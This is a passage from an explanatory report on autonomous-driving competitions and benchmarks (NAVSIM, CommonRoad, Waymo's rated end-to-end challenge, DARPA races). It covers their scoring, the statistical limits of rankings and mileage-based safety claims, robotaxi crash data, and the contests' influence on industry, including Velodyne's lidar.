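NAVSIM avoids the problem by requiring only one plan per situation. The simulator then moves the car along that plan for a few seconds, in a simplified overhead view of the scene, and checks for collisions, departures from the road, progress and comfort. As in a closed-loop test, the score depends on what happens when the car follows the plan, but the program never has to react to the results. The program doesn't lose points for a safe lane change just because the human driver stayed in lane. A plan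 that hits a parked car scores zero, but NAVSIM may not detect the drift in the example above if it takes several plans for the car to reach the parked cars.

The score has the same form as nuPlan's. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports that human drivers scored 94.8 in the first version, while the rule-based part of the 2023 nuPlan winner, which was given exact positions instead of camera images, scored 89.1. At least one research program has since reached 94.5, which is impressive, but the score covers only a few seconds of driving at a time.

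The 2025 contest used a harder second version. According to its host, OpenDriveLab, this version added traffic that reacts and synthetic camera images from viewpoints the recorded car never had. The images let the organisers test what a program does after a small error has put the car in the wrong place. NVIDIA won the June round, its second win in a row in end-to-end driving, according to NVIDIA (2025). The team Simple won the autumn round with 53.06 points. This score is not comparable with the earlier scores above 90 because both the situations and the metric had changed. It is unclear whether a round took place in 2026.

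### CommonRoad's four criteria

The Technical University of Munich has run a contest for planners on its CommonRoad benchmark since 2021. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe the fourth edition in *Results of the 2024 CommonRoad Motion Planning Competition for Autonomous Vehicles*. The final phase ran from August to December 2024, according to CommonRoad's *Motion Planning Competition for Autonomous Vehicles 2024* (2024). Teams practised on public scenarios, then submitted programs that the organisers ran on hidden scenarios, where other vehicles reacted to the program's driving. Every program had six hours on the same computer, so a slow planner solved fewer scenarios.

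The organisers name four criteria: efficiency, safety, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. A planner first has to reach its goal without colliding, leaving the road or doing anything the car physically could not. Each solved scenario then gets a cost, and lower is better:

cost = 0.01 × jerk + 22 × steering + 8 × closeness + 5 × offset

Jerk measures sudden changes in acceleration, steering measures how fast the wheels turn left or right, closeness depends on the distance to obstacles ahead, and offset is the distance from the lane centre. The penalties for all four add up over the drive. Four seconds half a metre off the centre add 5 penalty points, and four seconds 10 metres behind another car add 4.3.

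The winning team came from four universities, including the organisers' own. Its program used two planners. On ordinary roads, it generated many candidate paths about every 0.3 seconds and chose the one that scored best. At junctions without signals, it also modelled what other drivers expected. A level-0 driver ignores everyone else, a level-1 driver assumes the others are at level 0, and a level-2 driver assumes they are at level 1. The program estimated each driver's level, chose the manoeuvre with the best expected result, and revised its estimate from what the driver then did.

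Huang and colleagues ran this program and the 2023 winner, from Stony Brook University, on the same 360 scenarios. This allowed them to compare old and new programs, which was not possible at ELROB.

| Result | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Both solved it | 131 |
| Only the 2024 winner solved it | 112 |
| Only the 2023 winner solved it | 55 |
| Neither solved it | 62 |

The newer program solved 243 scenarios and the older one 186. Both solved 131 of the same scenarios, so 112 were solved only by the newer program and 55 only by the older. If the programs were equally good and the scenarios independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 comparisons. No contest on a track has produced evidence this strong of a difference between two programs. But in the 131 scenarios that both solved, the older program's average cost was 3.2 and the newer one's 6.9, where lower is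 better. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to their own program's crude predictions of other vehicles, which made it too cautious. Which program is better depends on whether solving more scenarios matters more than driving well in them.

### Waymo's human ratings

From 2020 to 2025, Waymo held yearly contests using its own recorded driving data. The last round had four challenges and $72,000 in prizes (Waymo, 2025). One challenge covered end-to-end driving in rare situations, such as a pedestrian falling off a scooter.

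*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains how Waymo found these situations. An automatic search of 6.4 million miles of driving selected 6,888 miles, and reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving* gives the frequency as less than 0.003%, which is probably a mistake. Programs received images from eight cameras, the car's recent movement and an instruction to go left, right or straight on, and had to plan the next five seconds of driving.

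The test was open-loop because simulating the cameras realistically would have taken too many resources. Waymo used human ratings to avoid treating one driver's path as the only right answer. For each situation, software generated up to 64 possible paths, and trained raters picked three different ones, at least one of them good. Each started with 10 points. The raters deducted 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency, and could deduct more when a path had several faults.

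A program's path earns the rating of a nearby rated path, less a penalty if it is too far away:

score = s × 0.1^(e − 1) if e is above 1, and s otherwise

Here s is the rating and e is the larger of two ratios, the error along the road divided by its tolerance and the sideways error divided by its tolerance. At speeds of 11 metres per second or more, the tolerance after three seconds is 4 metres along the road and 1 metre sideways. A path 1.2 metres to the side of one rated 10 therefore scores 6.3. At 1.5 metres the formula gives 3.2, but the minimum score is 4.

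The tolerance along the road is generous because distance is hard to judge from camera images. It reaches 7.2 metres after five seconds, so if the best-rated path stops 2 metres short of a pedestrian, a plan that stops 3 metres farther on, hitting the pedestrian, can still get full marks.

Waymo checked the ratings against closed-loop simulation. The supplement to *WOD-E2E* (2026) reports that the highest-rated path was also the simulator's best in 82% of cases, while the path closest to the recorded one was the simulator's best in 51%. This supports the use of raters, but the check covered only the rated paths, not a program's path a few metres from them.

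Of the six entries that Xu and colleagues describe in detail, Poutine scored highest, with 7.99, and the lowest scored 7.54. Poutine used a language model that takes images as input and generates written reasoning before it plans a path. Closeness to the recorded drive was again a poor guide to the rating score. WayNet had one of the smallest distance errors but a lower rating score than most. Waymo's *Challenges* states that there are no formal contests in 2026, although the leaderboards remain open.

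### Building a program for the score

Poutine's developers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and used the contest's rating score as the reward. AutoVLA, another entry with a language model, scored 7.56; its developers rewarded small distance errors instead. Poutine gained more from this training than AutoVLA did. Xu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the choice of reward, though the two entries also used different training data.

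Other contests have had similar entries. The nuPlan winner chose among its 15 paths with a formula that closely resembled the contest's own. The planner in *Driving on Registers* learns to predict NAVSIM's separate scores for qualities such as safety and efficiency, and picks the path with the best predicted scores.

Tuning a planner to the score isn't cheating, and it does no harm where the score rewards good driving, as when a planner avoids collisions because they lose it points. It becomes a problem when a planner can score higher without driving better, as with CARLA's early stopping or the nuPlan correction that had no effect on the driving. Teams in physical contests also tune their vehicles to the rules, but a program can try thousands of variations overnight and is much more likely to find a loophole.

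Repeated entries also tend to inflate a team's best score. CARLA allows 20 submissions a month, and Waymo allows six every 30 days. If chance typically shifts a program's score by 1 point, the best of 20 identical submissions will be about 1.9 points above the true value on average, and the best of six about 1.3. Keeping the test scenarios secret prevents teams from memorising them but does not remove this effect, so organisers would do better to rank the finalists on scenarios that no team has tried.

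Another safeguard is to test programs on a benchmark they were not built for. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues, 2025) compares eight planners from the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymo communities on version 2.1 of CARLA, although planners designed for CARLA start with an advantage.

### From the simulator to the road

A program can also learn a simulator's peculiarities, and each simulator leaves out something different. CARLA produces its own images, so software may rely on details that real cameras do not record. NuPlan excludes heavy rain and night driving, and its pedestrians repeat their recorded movements even if the car is about to hit them.

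Perception errors are hard to simulate. When Karnchanachari and colleagues added random errors to the positions of other road users, a learned planner's score fell only from 0.67 to 0.64. Real errors can be much worse than random noise. The Munich car in Las Vegas swerved to avoid a car that did not exist, and a simulator would reproduce such a failure only if its designers had thought of it.

Even real driving data from one city may not represent driving in another. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained a planner only on data from Las Vegas and tested it in four cities with traffic that reacted to it. It scored 0.57 in Las Vegas, 0.50 in Boston, 0.32 in Pittsburgh and 0.18 in Singapore, where people drive on the left.

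Few researchers check their simulated results on a real car, largely because fitting a new planner into a complete driving system is tedious. Würsching, Mascetta and colleagues built a public link between CommonRoad and Autoware, an open-source driving system for real vehicles, which they describe in *Simplifying Sim-to-Real Transfer in Autonomous Driving*. The organisers could use it to run the winning programs from 2023 and 2024 in the same car on a test track, and see whether the 2024 program still completes more scenarios and the 2023 program still drives more smoothly.

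## What a contest ranking says about a car's ability and safety

The conditions of a contest determine what its results mean. The table compares nine contests, and a dash means that the point is unclear from public accounts.

| Contest | Who builds the vehicle | Do teams know the course? | Traffic | Help from people | Runs that count | Full scores published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA Urban Challenge, 2007 | Teams | Roads a day or two before, route 5 minutes before | 10 other robots, about 30 human drivers | Forbidden | 1 final of three missions | No, penalties missing |
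| ELROB mule task, 2016 | Teams or companies | – | Hardly any | Costs points, by number and duration | Best one | Yes |
| Intelligent Vehicle Future Challenge, 2017 | Teams | Roads yes, tasks 30 minutes before | More than 20 human drivers | – | – | No |
| Hyundai, 2021 | Hyundai, with teams' equipment | Yes | 5 rivals | – | 1 | Times and violations |
| SparkFun, 2013 | Teams | Yes | Rivals | – | Sum of 3 | Partly |
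| Carolo-Cup | Teams | No | None, but boxes as obstacles | Costs penalty metres | – | Partly |
| Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge, 2011 | Teams | – | Rivals in two platoons | A person could steer | 15 heats | – |
| Abu Dhabi racing league, 2025 | Organisers, identical cars | Yes | 5 rivals | Forbidden | 1 final | Partly |
| CommonRoad, 2024 | Nobody, programs only | No | Simulated, reacting | Impossible | Many scenarios | Yes |

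Contests with real traffic tend to count very few runs. CommonRoad counts many, but no car has to drive.

### Is the winner's car the best?

Suppose car A completes a course in 90% of attempts and car B in 70%. If each gets one run, only A finishes in 27% of contests and only B in 7%. In the other 66%, both or neither finish, so the cars can't be ranked by whether they finished. Organisers would need about 60 runs per car to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

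Luck can decide a single final. Boss, the 2007 winner, might have stayed stuck beside a concrete wall, and Kinetiz won at Imola only after three faster cars had dropped out.

Luck alone does not explain the rankings. Behnke notes that Stanford had the fastest vehicle in the 2005 desert race and Carnegie Mellon had the second and third fastest. Two years later, the same two universities took the top two places in the Urban Challenge. If all 11 finalists had been equally good, the chance of those two taking the top two places would have been 1 in 55.

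This consistency shows that the teams were strong, but not that their software was the best, because experience, money and test time also carry over from one contest to the next. Budgets were unequal, since only some Urban Challenge teams had DARPA grants, but Talos came only fourth despite its lavish equipment.

Hardware can also substitute for the ability a contest is meant to test. *Robotics competitions as benchmarks for AI research* describes a robot football league in which results depended much more on fast wheels and special kicking devices than on intelligent play. In a 2005 rescue contest, a robot could multiply its score by detecting the same victim with several kinds of sensor. A human operator could find the victim on camera and then report the same person again with the other sensors.

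The racing leagues solve the hardware problem by supplying identical cars, but that rules out any comparison of sensor designs.

#### The best of several runs

Counting only a team's best run inflates its score, as repeated submissions to a simulation contest do, and favours erratic cars. For example, if car A always scores 85 points and car B scores 100 in half its runs and 60 in the other half, A has the higher average, 85 against 80, but B ranks higher if any of its runs scores 100.

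| What counts | B's expected result | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 80 | 50% |
| Best of two runs | 90 | 25% |
| Best of three runs | 95 | 12.5% |
| Average of ten runs | 80 | 83% |

If only the best attempt counts, allowing more attempts makes the ranking worse, because the erratic car gets more chances at a good result. Counting only the best attempt also favors a car that gets more attempts than an identical one. If two copies of B enter and one gets a second attempt, its expected result is 90, while the other's is 80. This could happen under ELROB's best-run rule.

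Scoring a car by its best run makes sense for a speed record, but for a vehicle that has to deliver supplies every day, the average run is more useful and the worst run may matter most.

### Does finishing show that a car is safe?

A car that drives n miles without a failure may have been lucky. If it fails at a constant rate of f per mile, the chance of n clean miles is:

(1 − f)ⁿ ≈ e^(−fn)

To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, one sets this chance to 5% and solves for f. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so:

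95% upper bound on f ≈ 3 / n

Boss drove about 55 miles in the Urban Challenge without a collision. At 95% confidence, that rules out only collision rates above 3/55 per mile, or about one every 18 miles. A car that averaged one crash every 100 miles would still have a 58% chance of driving 55 miles without one. American drivers have about one reported crash per 526,000 miles.

*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies the same reasoning to road testing. In 2013 American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is five million times the distance Boss drove. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover those miles.

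More frequent events need fewer miles. The last two distances below follow from the 3/n rule and the human rates in the same report.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

These are minimum distances, since a real fleet will have some failures. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would need to drive 8.8 billion miles before that rate could be estimated to within 20%. This would take the same hundred cars about 400 years.

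The bound also assumes that the test miles resemble the miles the car will drive in use and that the car stays the same. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post by a safety engineer to a mailing list, points out that any software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. Human crash rates also vary so much that it is hard to say what rate a self-driving car must beat. These objections apply even more strongly to contests. A clean run at Victorville is evidence about one version of the software, in fine weather, on roads without pedestrians.

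### Robotaxis and human drivers

Robotaxi fleets have now driven far enough for a real comparison. Waymo, the Alphabet company whose cars carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, had driven 271.3 million such miles by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
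| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected at the rate for human drivers. The difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

The total distance is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but it does not show whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. RAND's figure applies only if nobody dies, and Waymo's published rates combine deaths with serious injuries. At the national rate for human drivers, one would expect only about three deaths over that distance, which is too few for a precise comparison.

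To calculate the human benchmark, Waymo leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because drivers don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that increase, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The reduction also depends on the city, because the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's injury rates in the two cities are similar, at 0.67 and 0.56. Waymo's overall rate is 66% below even the Phoenix benchmark.

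The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. It counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, 22% of the 736 it considered across all companies. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. For injury crashes, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

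IIHS found a much smaller advantage in San Francisco, 35%, whereas Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two analyses count different crashes over different periods, but the size of the gap suggests that the human baseline also matters. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% above the human rate, though the sample was small.

Insurance claims provide another check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Against only recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so better brakes and newer cars explain very little of the difference. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re made this comparison together, so IIHS is the more independent source.

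Together, these results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers where they operate, but the evidence does not extend to every road. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow.

#### Other companies' cars

The crash data also can't replace a contest ranking, because companies have to report crashes but not mileage. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, two other robotaxi companies. Without their mileage, nobody outside the companies can calculate which of the three had the lowest crash rate.

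*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the types of crashes rather than their number, which doesn't require the missing mileage. It can therefore cover every company reporting to the federal regulator, although most of the driverless crashes involve Waymo. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path make up less than half as large a share of driverless crashes as of human drivers' crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car ran into the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times that another vehicle ran into it. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one.

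Waymo's figures fit this pattern. Its injury crashes at intersections are 96% below the human benchmark, but its rear-end injury crashes are only 48% below it. Better software can do less about a crash that somebody else causes. Jang notes that abrupt braking could lead to such crashes and make the ratio look too favourable, but found no sign of this in how the cars were moving at impact.

### Do better results mean better cars?

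Progress is easiest to establish when the task stays nearly the same and results improve greatly. The best vehicle in DARPA's first desert race covered 7.32 miles, and the next year four vehicles covered 132 miles within the time limit. Differences between the two courses could not plausibly explain so large a gain. Some of the improvement came from practice, however. Behnke reports that the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams drove hundreds of kilometres through comparable terrain before the second race.

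Most organisers change the task on purpose. Behnke argues that they have to make the rules more demanding as robots improve, while keeping the task feasible enough to attract entrants. If they do this well, the share of successful robots stays roughly constant however fast the technology advances. Flat results, such as some of ELROB's, can therefore occur even when the robots have improved considerably.

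A harder contest task shows only what the organisers hoped for until some cars complete it. China's contest went from a single traffic light in 2009 to unmapped parking areas in 2024, which suggests that the cars had become much better, but reports that name only the winner don't show how many cars completed the task.

Entrants can also influence how the rules change. *Robotics competitions as benchmarks for AI research* observes that teams with specialised equipment benefit from rules that keep it useful. In robot rescue contests, most teams relied on tele-operation, so rewarding autonomy would have given existing teams no advantage, and rule changes tended not to encourage it. A similar tendency may help explain why ELROB's rescue robots were still tele-operated in 2024.

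When a contest has to change its task, a fixed point of comparison helps. The Abu Dhabi racing league, for example, compares its cars with a professional driver on the same circuit.

### The organisers' reply

The better argument for contests is that they reveal failures that a laboratory would miss or leave out of its papers, which holds even if a ranking is imprecise. *Robotics competitions as benchmarks for AI research* makes this argument, though it also criticizes contests. Everybody notices when a robot fails in public, while researchers seldom publish negative results. A contest also has a fixed date, so a robot has to be maintainable and adaptable as well as intelligent.

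Self-driving contests have exposed problems that a laboratory would be unlikely to test for, such as the television screen that disrupted Boss's GPS and the combination of errors that made TUM's car spin in Las Vegas.

A single run is much more informative for finding faults than for ranking cars. One failure proves that the failure can happen, but one clean run rules out only very high failure rates, so contests are better at finding faults than at certifying cars. To benefit fully, other researchers need to know why the vehicle failed, which they can seldom learn just from watching the contest. The joint study of the collision between Talos and Skynet was so useful because both teams shared their logs.

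### Repeated runs, shared data and fixed tasks

Researchers have proposed several ways to make contests more like experiments. The slides *Using Competitions and Simulations* say this idea emerged around 2011 and link it to two European projects, RoCKIn and euRathlon. *An Experimental Protocol for Benchmarking Robotic Indoor Navigation*, by Sprunk, Röwekämper and colleagues, criticizes events like the Urban Challenge for requiring everyone to bring their robots to one place and for producing a ranking of systems rather than an analysis.

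Their alternative is for indoor robots, but most of it would work for cars. A robot drives the same route 12 times through an atrium, a lounge, an office and a hallway. Each lap represents a month of operation. A fixed plan schedules 34 kinds of change, such as closing doors, moving chairs or having two people block the hallway. Markers on the ceiling and a camera on the robot show whether it has really reached each waypoint.

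A reference robot, a common commercial model with standard software, then drives the same route under the same plan, so that laboratories can compare results from different buildings. Suppose a new robot reaches 90% of its waypoints in one building, where the reference robot reaches 75%. In a harder building, another new robot reaches 72%, where the reference robot reaches 60%. Both new robots did 1.2 times as well as the reference robot, although their raw scores differ by 18 points. The method assumes that a harder building lowers every robot's score by the same proportion, which may not hold if one relies on cameras and another on lidar. Sprunk and colleagues tried the protocol in two research groups with two kinds of robot.

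Driving contests have adopted parts of this approach:

- **Repeated runs.** SparkFun added up three runs in 2013, and the Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge held 15 heats in 2011. Simulation contests go much further.
- **Shared data.** ELROB gives teams sensor recordings in return for their own, and KITTI, nuPlan and Waymo have published large collections of recorded driving.
- **Fixed tasks.** The CommonRoad researchers ran two years' winners on the same 360 scenarios. Physical contests have rarely kept a course unchanged for long, apart from SparkFun's early lap around its building.

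ELROB does not fully meet its stated aim of being a benchmark that can compare robots reproducibly (Schneider, Röhling and colleagues, 2010), because officials move obstacles between runs so that teams can't learn the course by watching. As a compromise, organizers could draw up several layouts in advance, keep them secret, and have every vehicle drive all of them in a random order.

Another proposal is to test one robot on many different tasks. HuroCup, a contest for humanoid robots, adds up the scores from eight events, including a sprint, an obstacle run and carrying weights over uneven ground. Equipment that helps in only one event is a burden in the others. ELROB has enough tasks to combine scores this way, but it ranks robots separately for each task, and a convoy truck would probably be unable to search a building.

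Cost is the main obstacle to repeated runs with real vehicles. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that somebody has to reset the scene after every physical test, an expense that doesn't arise when testing language programs. With full-size cars, organisers also need safety crews and closed roads. DARPA would have had to hold the Urban Challenge final every day for two months to give each finalist 60 runs.

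## How the contests influenced research and industry

The Urban Challenge was too short to show precisely which car was best, but it helped Google find engineers for its self-driving car project, which began in 2009. The contests also influenced sensors, software and government programmes. The evidence is strongest for their effect on people and weakest for how governments used the results. Ten years after the first desert race, DARPA (2014) wrote that the effects of its contests on the technology were not easy to quantify.

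### From the contests to Google

Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's teams in 2005 and 2007, went on to lead Google's project. In an anniversary article by New Equipment Digest (2017), he recalls that the first people he hired had all taken part in the Urban Challenge. They were Mike Montemerlo, Chris Urmson, Anthony Levandowski, Dirk Haehnel and Dmitri Dolgov.

Older documents support this. Stanford University's list of its 2007 team has Montemerlo as software lead, Dolgov in planning, Haehnel in mapping and tracking, and Levandowski in sensors. Urmson had been the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's winning team. In an October 2010 blog post, copied on the blog Metasurfing (2010), Google said it had gathered some of the best engineers from DARPA's contests, and named three of these five. The project then had about 15 members, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2010),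 so Thrun and these five would have made up about 40% of the team.

Google had ties to the teams before it hired from them. Geo Week News' *DARPA Urban Challenge* lists the company as a sponsor of both Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and its co-founder Larry Page flew in to watch the final.

#### The companies that followed

Shift Magazine's *Self-Driving DNA* (2019) lists eleven companies with roots in DARPA's contests. Nine of them worked on self-driving road vehicles.

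| Company | Founder or leader | Part in the contests |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, formerly Google's project | Sebastian Thrun | Led Stanford's teams |
| Zoox | Jesse Levinson | Developed algorithms for Stanford's 2007 car |
| Aurora | Chris Urmson | Helped lead Carnegie Mellon's teams |
| Argo AI | Bryan Salesky | Led Carnegie Mellon's software engineering in 2007 |
| Nuro | Dave Ferguson | Led Carnegie Mellon's planning team in 2007 |
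| Cruise | Kyle Vogt | Built a pickup for the 2004 race with fellow MIT students |
| May Mobility | Edwin Olson | Worked on MIT's 2007 car |
| Optimus Ride | Sertac Karaman and Albert Huang | Worked on MIT's 2007 car |
| Torc Robotics | Michael Fleming | Entered the Urban Challenge with Virginia Tech |

All nine companies can be traced to the four universities whose cars took the first four places in 2007. Success in the contest may have helped people start companies, but these universities would probably have produced founders anyway. The magazine chose companies for their links to the contests, so its list cannot show how common such links were. In 2017 more than 40 companies had permits to test self-driving cars in California, including Apple, BMW and Samsung, which are not on the list.

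Some links between the contests and later companies are easy to overstate. Torc was already a Virginia Tech spin-off when it entered the Urban Challenge, so the result cannot have led to its founding, though Torc's *14 Years After the DARPA Urban Challenge* credits the race with one of the company's core values. R&D World traces Cruise and Zoox to Carnegie Mellon, but Cruise co-founder Kyle Vogt studied at MIT, and Zoox co-founder Jesse Levinson is on Stanford's team list.

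Google was also a more immediate influence on some founders than the contest was. Urmson and Salesky both worked there before starting their own companies. New Equipment Digest reports that other contest veterans grew rich on Google stock options and then left to found companies. The contest helped them all get into Google, where they gained several more years of experience.

#### Fewer traces in China and South Korea

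There is much less evidence from China. China Daily's *Jiang Ruhai, founder of Juche* (2022) profiles an engineer who joined the Hefei research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2011. A team from the Hefei institutes came third in China's contest in 2013, and in 2018 Jiang started Juche, a maker of low-cost driverless shuttles. However, the profile does not mention the contest, and Jiang may have had nothing to do with the team.

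The Beijing Institute of Technology has a clearer record as an institution. According to its *Scientific Research*, its cars came second in 2009 and first in 2013, and it later developed an electric bus and, with the manufacturer Sany, an electric truck. But it had already helped build a driverless vehicle in the 1990s, so it would probably have continued this work without a contest.

In South Korea, Hyundai uses its contest to recruit. The influence of contestants who join an existing carmaker is harder to trace than that of contestants who found companies.

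### How a desert race produced a lidar

The best example of a contest leading to a product is Velodyne's spinning lidar. Velodyne made loudspeakers when its founder, David Hall, entered a Toyota pickup in the 2004 desert race. The truck detected obstacles with two cameras on its roof, according to Vision Systems Design's *Velodyne donates lidar and robotic artifacts to Smithsonian*. Software can estimate distance from the differences between the two images, but the race convinced Hall that this method was too limited (Velodyne, 2013).

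For the 2005 race, Hall built a sensor with 64 lasers on a spinning wheel two feet across. PBS reports that the mounting failed after 26 miles and cut power to the navigation system. That was only the median distance that day, though Velodyne calls it a strong showing. Hall then gave up racing to sell the sensor.

Most earlier lidars swept a single flat plane and could miss anything above or below it. Velodyne's sensor measured about a million distances a second, all around the car. Its 64 beams covered 26 degrees from top to bottom, so they were about 0.4 degrees apart. At ten turns a second, each laser took a measurement every 0.23 degrees. At a distance of 50 metres, the points were 20 cm apart sideways and 36 cm apart vertically. A car 1.5 metres high appeared in about four rows, from which software could roughly estimate its shape.

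Velodyne's sensor cost $75,000. By November 2007 the company had sold tens of them, according to its president, Bruce Hall. Nearly all the figures on how many contest cars carried the sensor come from the company.

| Contest | Cars or teams with a Velodyne lidar | Among the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Urban Challenge, 2007 | 7 of 11 finalists | 5 of the 6 that crossed the line |
| China, 2013 | 8 of 11 | All of the top eight |
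| China, 2015 | 17 of 20 | All of the top five |
| China, 2018 | 20 of 27 | The winner |

The figure for the six Urban Challenge finishers comes from a Velodyne press release, *Velodyne Lidar Tops Winning Urban Challenge Vehicles* (Business Wire, 2007). *Cornell Racing Team and Velodyne's Lidar Sensor* (Robohub, 2008) confirms it for one of them, Cornell's Skynet. The 2015 figures come from *Velodyne 3D LiDAR Sensors Used to Win Intelligent Vehicle Future Challenge* (Unmanned Systems Technology, 2015), which reports a company announcement.

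The Urban Challenge figures do not show that the sensor helped cars finish. If it had made no difference, at least five of the six finishers would still have carried it about 20% of the time. The result from China in 2013 is more striking, because eight equipped cars would take the top eight of eleven places by chance only once in 165 contests. But teams that could afford such a sensor could probably also afford more engineers and testing.

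By 2018 Velodyne had a direct interest in the Chinese contest, which it sponsored. It promised the winners three more sensors, which would help keep its products on the leading cars (Velodyne, 2019). The winning car carried three of Velodyne's smaller models rather than the original 64-laser sensor. Velodyne's count of 27 teams probably includes the six that did not take part.

Velodyne reports that its lidar was used outside the contests, on top of Google's cars for all of their first two million miles on public roads. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute also describes a revolving lidar on those cars but does not name the maker.

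Lidar would probably have reached cars without Velodyne. The German company Ibeo entered its own team in the Urban Challenge and showed a prototype scanner priced at €40,000. It hoped to sell scanners to carmakers for €200 each by 2010–2012 if one placed a large order. The races deserve more credit for the single sensor with an all-round view, which Velodyne's David Hall built specifically for one of them.

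### Which methods lasted

Boss's software had separate layers for choosing a route, deciding how to behave in traffic and planning the next few seconds of movement. More than a decade later, Badue and colleagues described this as the typical arrangement, with perception as a separate part. The Munich racing team also kept perception, planning and control separate, an arrangement Betz and colleagues call classical. Layers let engineers test each part alone and find which one caused an error. However, this is a fairly obvious way to organise a robot's software, so its survival is weak evidence that the contests influenced later cars.

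Detailed maps are more closely connected to the contests. DARPA provided the maps in 2007, and Google later made its own for whole cities. In *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles*, Urmson explains that a map helped a car anticipate where other vehicles would go and concentrate on the right directions at a junction. A car turning right out of a side road, for example, mainly has to watch for traffic from the left. Concentrating on fewer directions saves computing time and makes the decision easier.

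Teams have made more use of lidar to locate their cars since 2007. To locate itself, Boss used lidar only to find painted lines, whereas KAIST's car in Seoul and the Munich car in Abu Dhabi matched their lidar points to a complete 3D map. A car that matches walls, poles and kerbs as well as painted lines still has features to use when the paint is worn.

Fixed rules have lasted less well. Boss was built on the assumption that other vehicles would follow their lanes, whereas Google trained its software to predict other road users from hundreds of thousands of miles of driving. Google also needed abilities on public roads that the contest software lacked, and by 2010 its engineers had added a camera and software to detect traffic lights and pedestrians. The Urban Challenge had no traffic lights or real pedestrians, although Tony Tether, DARPA's director at the time, recalls in New Equipment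 Digest that the cars had to recognise dummies as people and stop for them.

Learned software was already among the contest methods in 2005, when Stanford's car Stanley used it. The lidar could identify safe ground only near the car. The software learned what that ground looked like in the camera image, then searched for similar ground farther ahead, so Stanley could drive faster than with lidar alone. Stanley also learned to recognise bumpy ground and slow down. Urmson credits Stanford's victory with helping to establish machine learning in the field.

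End-to-end systems, which Hyundai required in its 2025 contests, depart further from the designs of 2007. Gasgoo's *Auto China 2026* (2026) reports end-to-end models and driverless delivery vehicles that need no detailed map at that year's Beijing motor show. Waymo, however, still maps its cities in advance.

### What governments did with the results

The clearest effect on government policy was inside DARPA. The 2004 race was its first major attempt to attract new people with a prize contest, and by 2014 DARPA was running three more contests, for radios that keep working despite interference, disaster-response robots, and programs that find and repair software flaws by themselves.

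Urmson and colleagues argue that DARPA's limited grants also pushed teams to find corporate sponsors, which led to lasting relationships with industry. Carnegie Mellon was still working with General Motors on autonomous driving in 2010. Norman Whitaker, who managed the Urban Challenge, told reporters that university deans had seen a "huge influx" of applications after earlier contests, but the report of his remarks gives no numbers.

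The direct military results were more modest. In 2002, the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, concluded that Congress's 2015 goal for unmanned ground vehicles could not be met. The two examples of military follow-up that DARPA gave in 2014 were development work by Oshkosh and Torc for the Marine Corps.

ELROB has a closer connection to buyers. The German Army's development centre helped write the 2024 scenarios, and the head of the armed forces' procurement office came to watch. She asked the teams to show what was feasible and where the limits were. An army captain on the jury valued seeing the systems in use, which a trade show does not offer. The trial therefore probably informs German procurement, but Fraunhofer FKIE does not name a vehicle that the army bought as a result.

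In China, the contest tested work that the state had already chosen to fund. Central South University's *Key technologies and integrated verification platform for autonomous driving vehicles* lists one project that received 15 million from 2013 to 2016 to develop driverless vehicles and a platform for checking them. If the unit is yuan, this was about 8% of the research programme's budget. The contest let the programme's managers compare projects on the road, but it is unclear whether the results affected which teams got further grants.

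### Would it have happened anyway?

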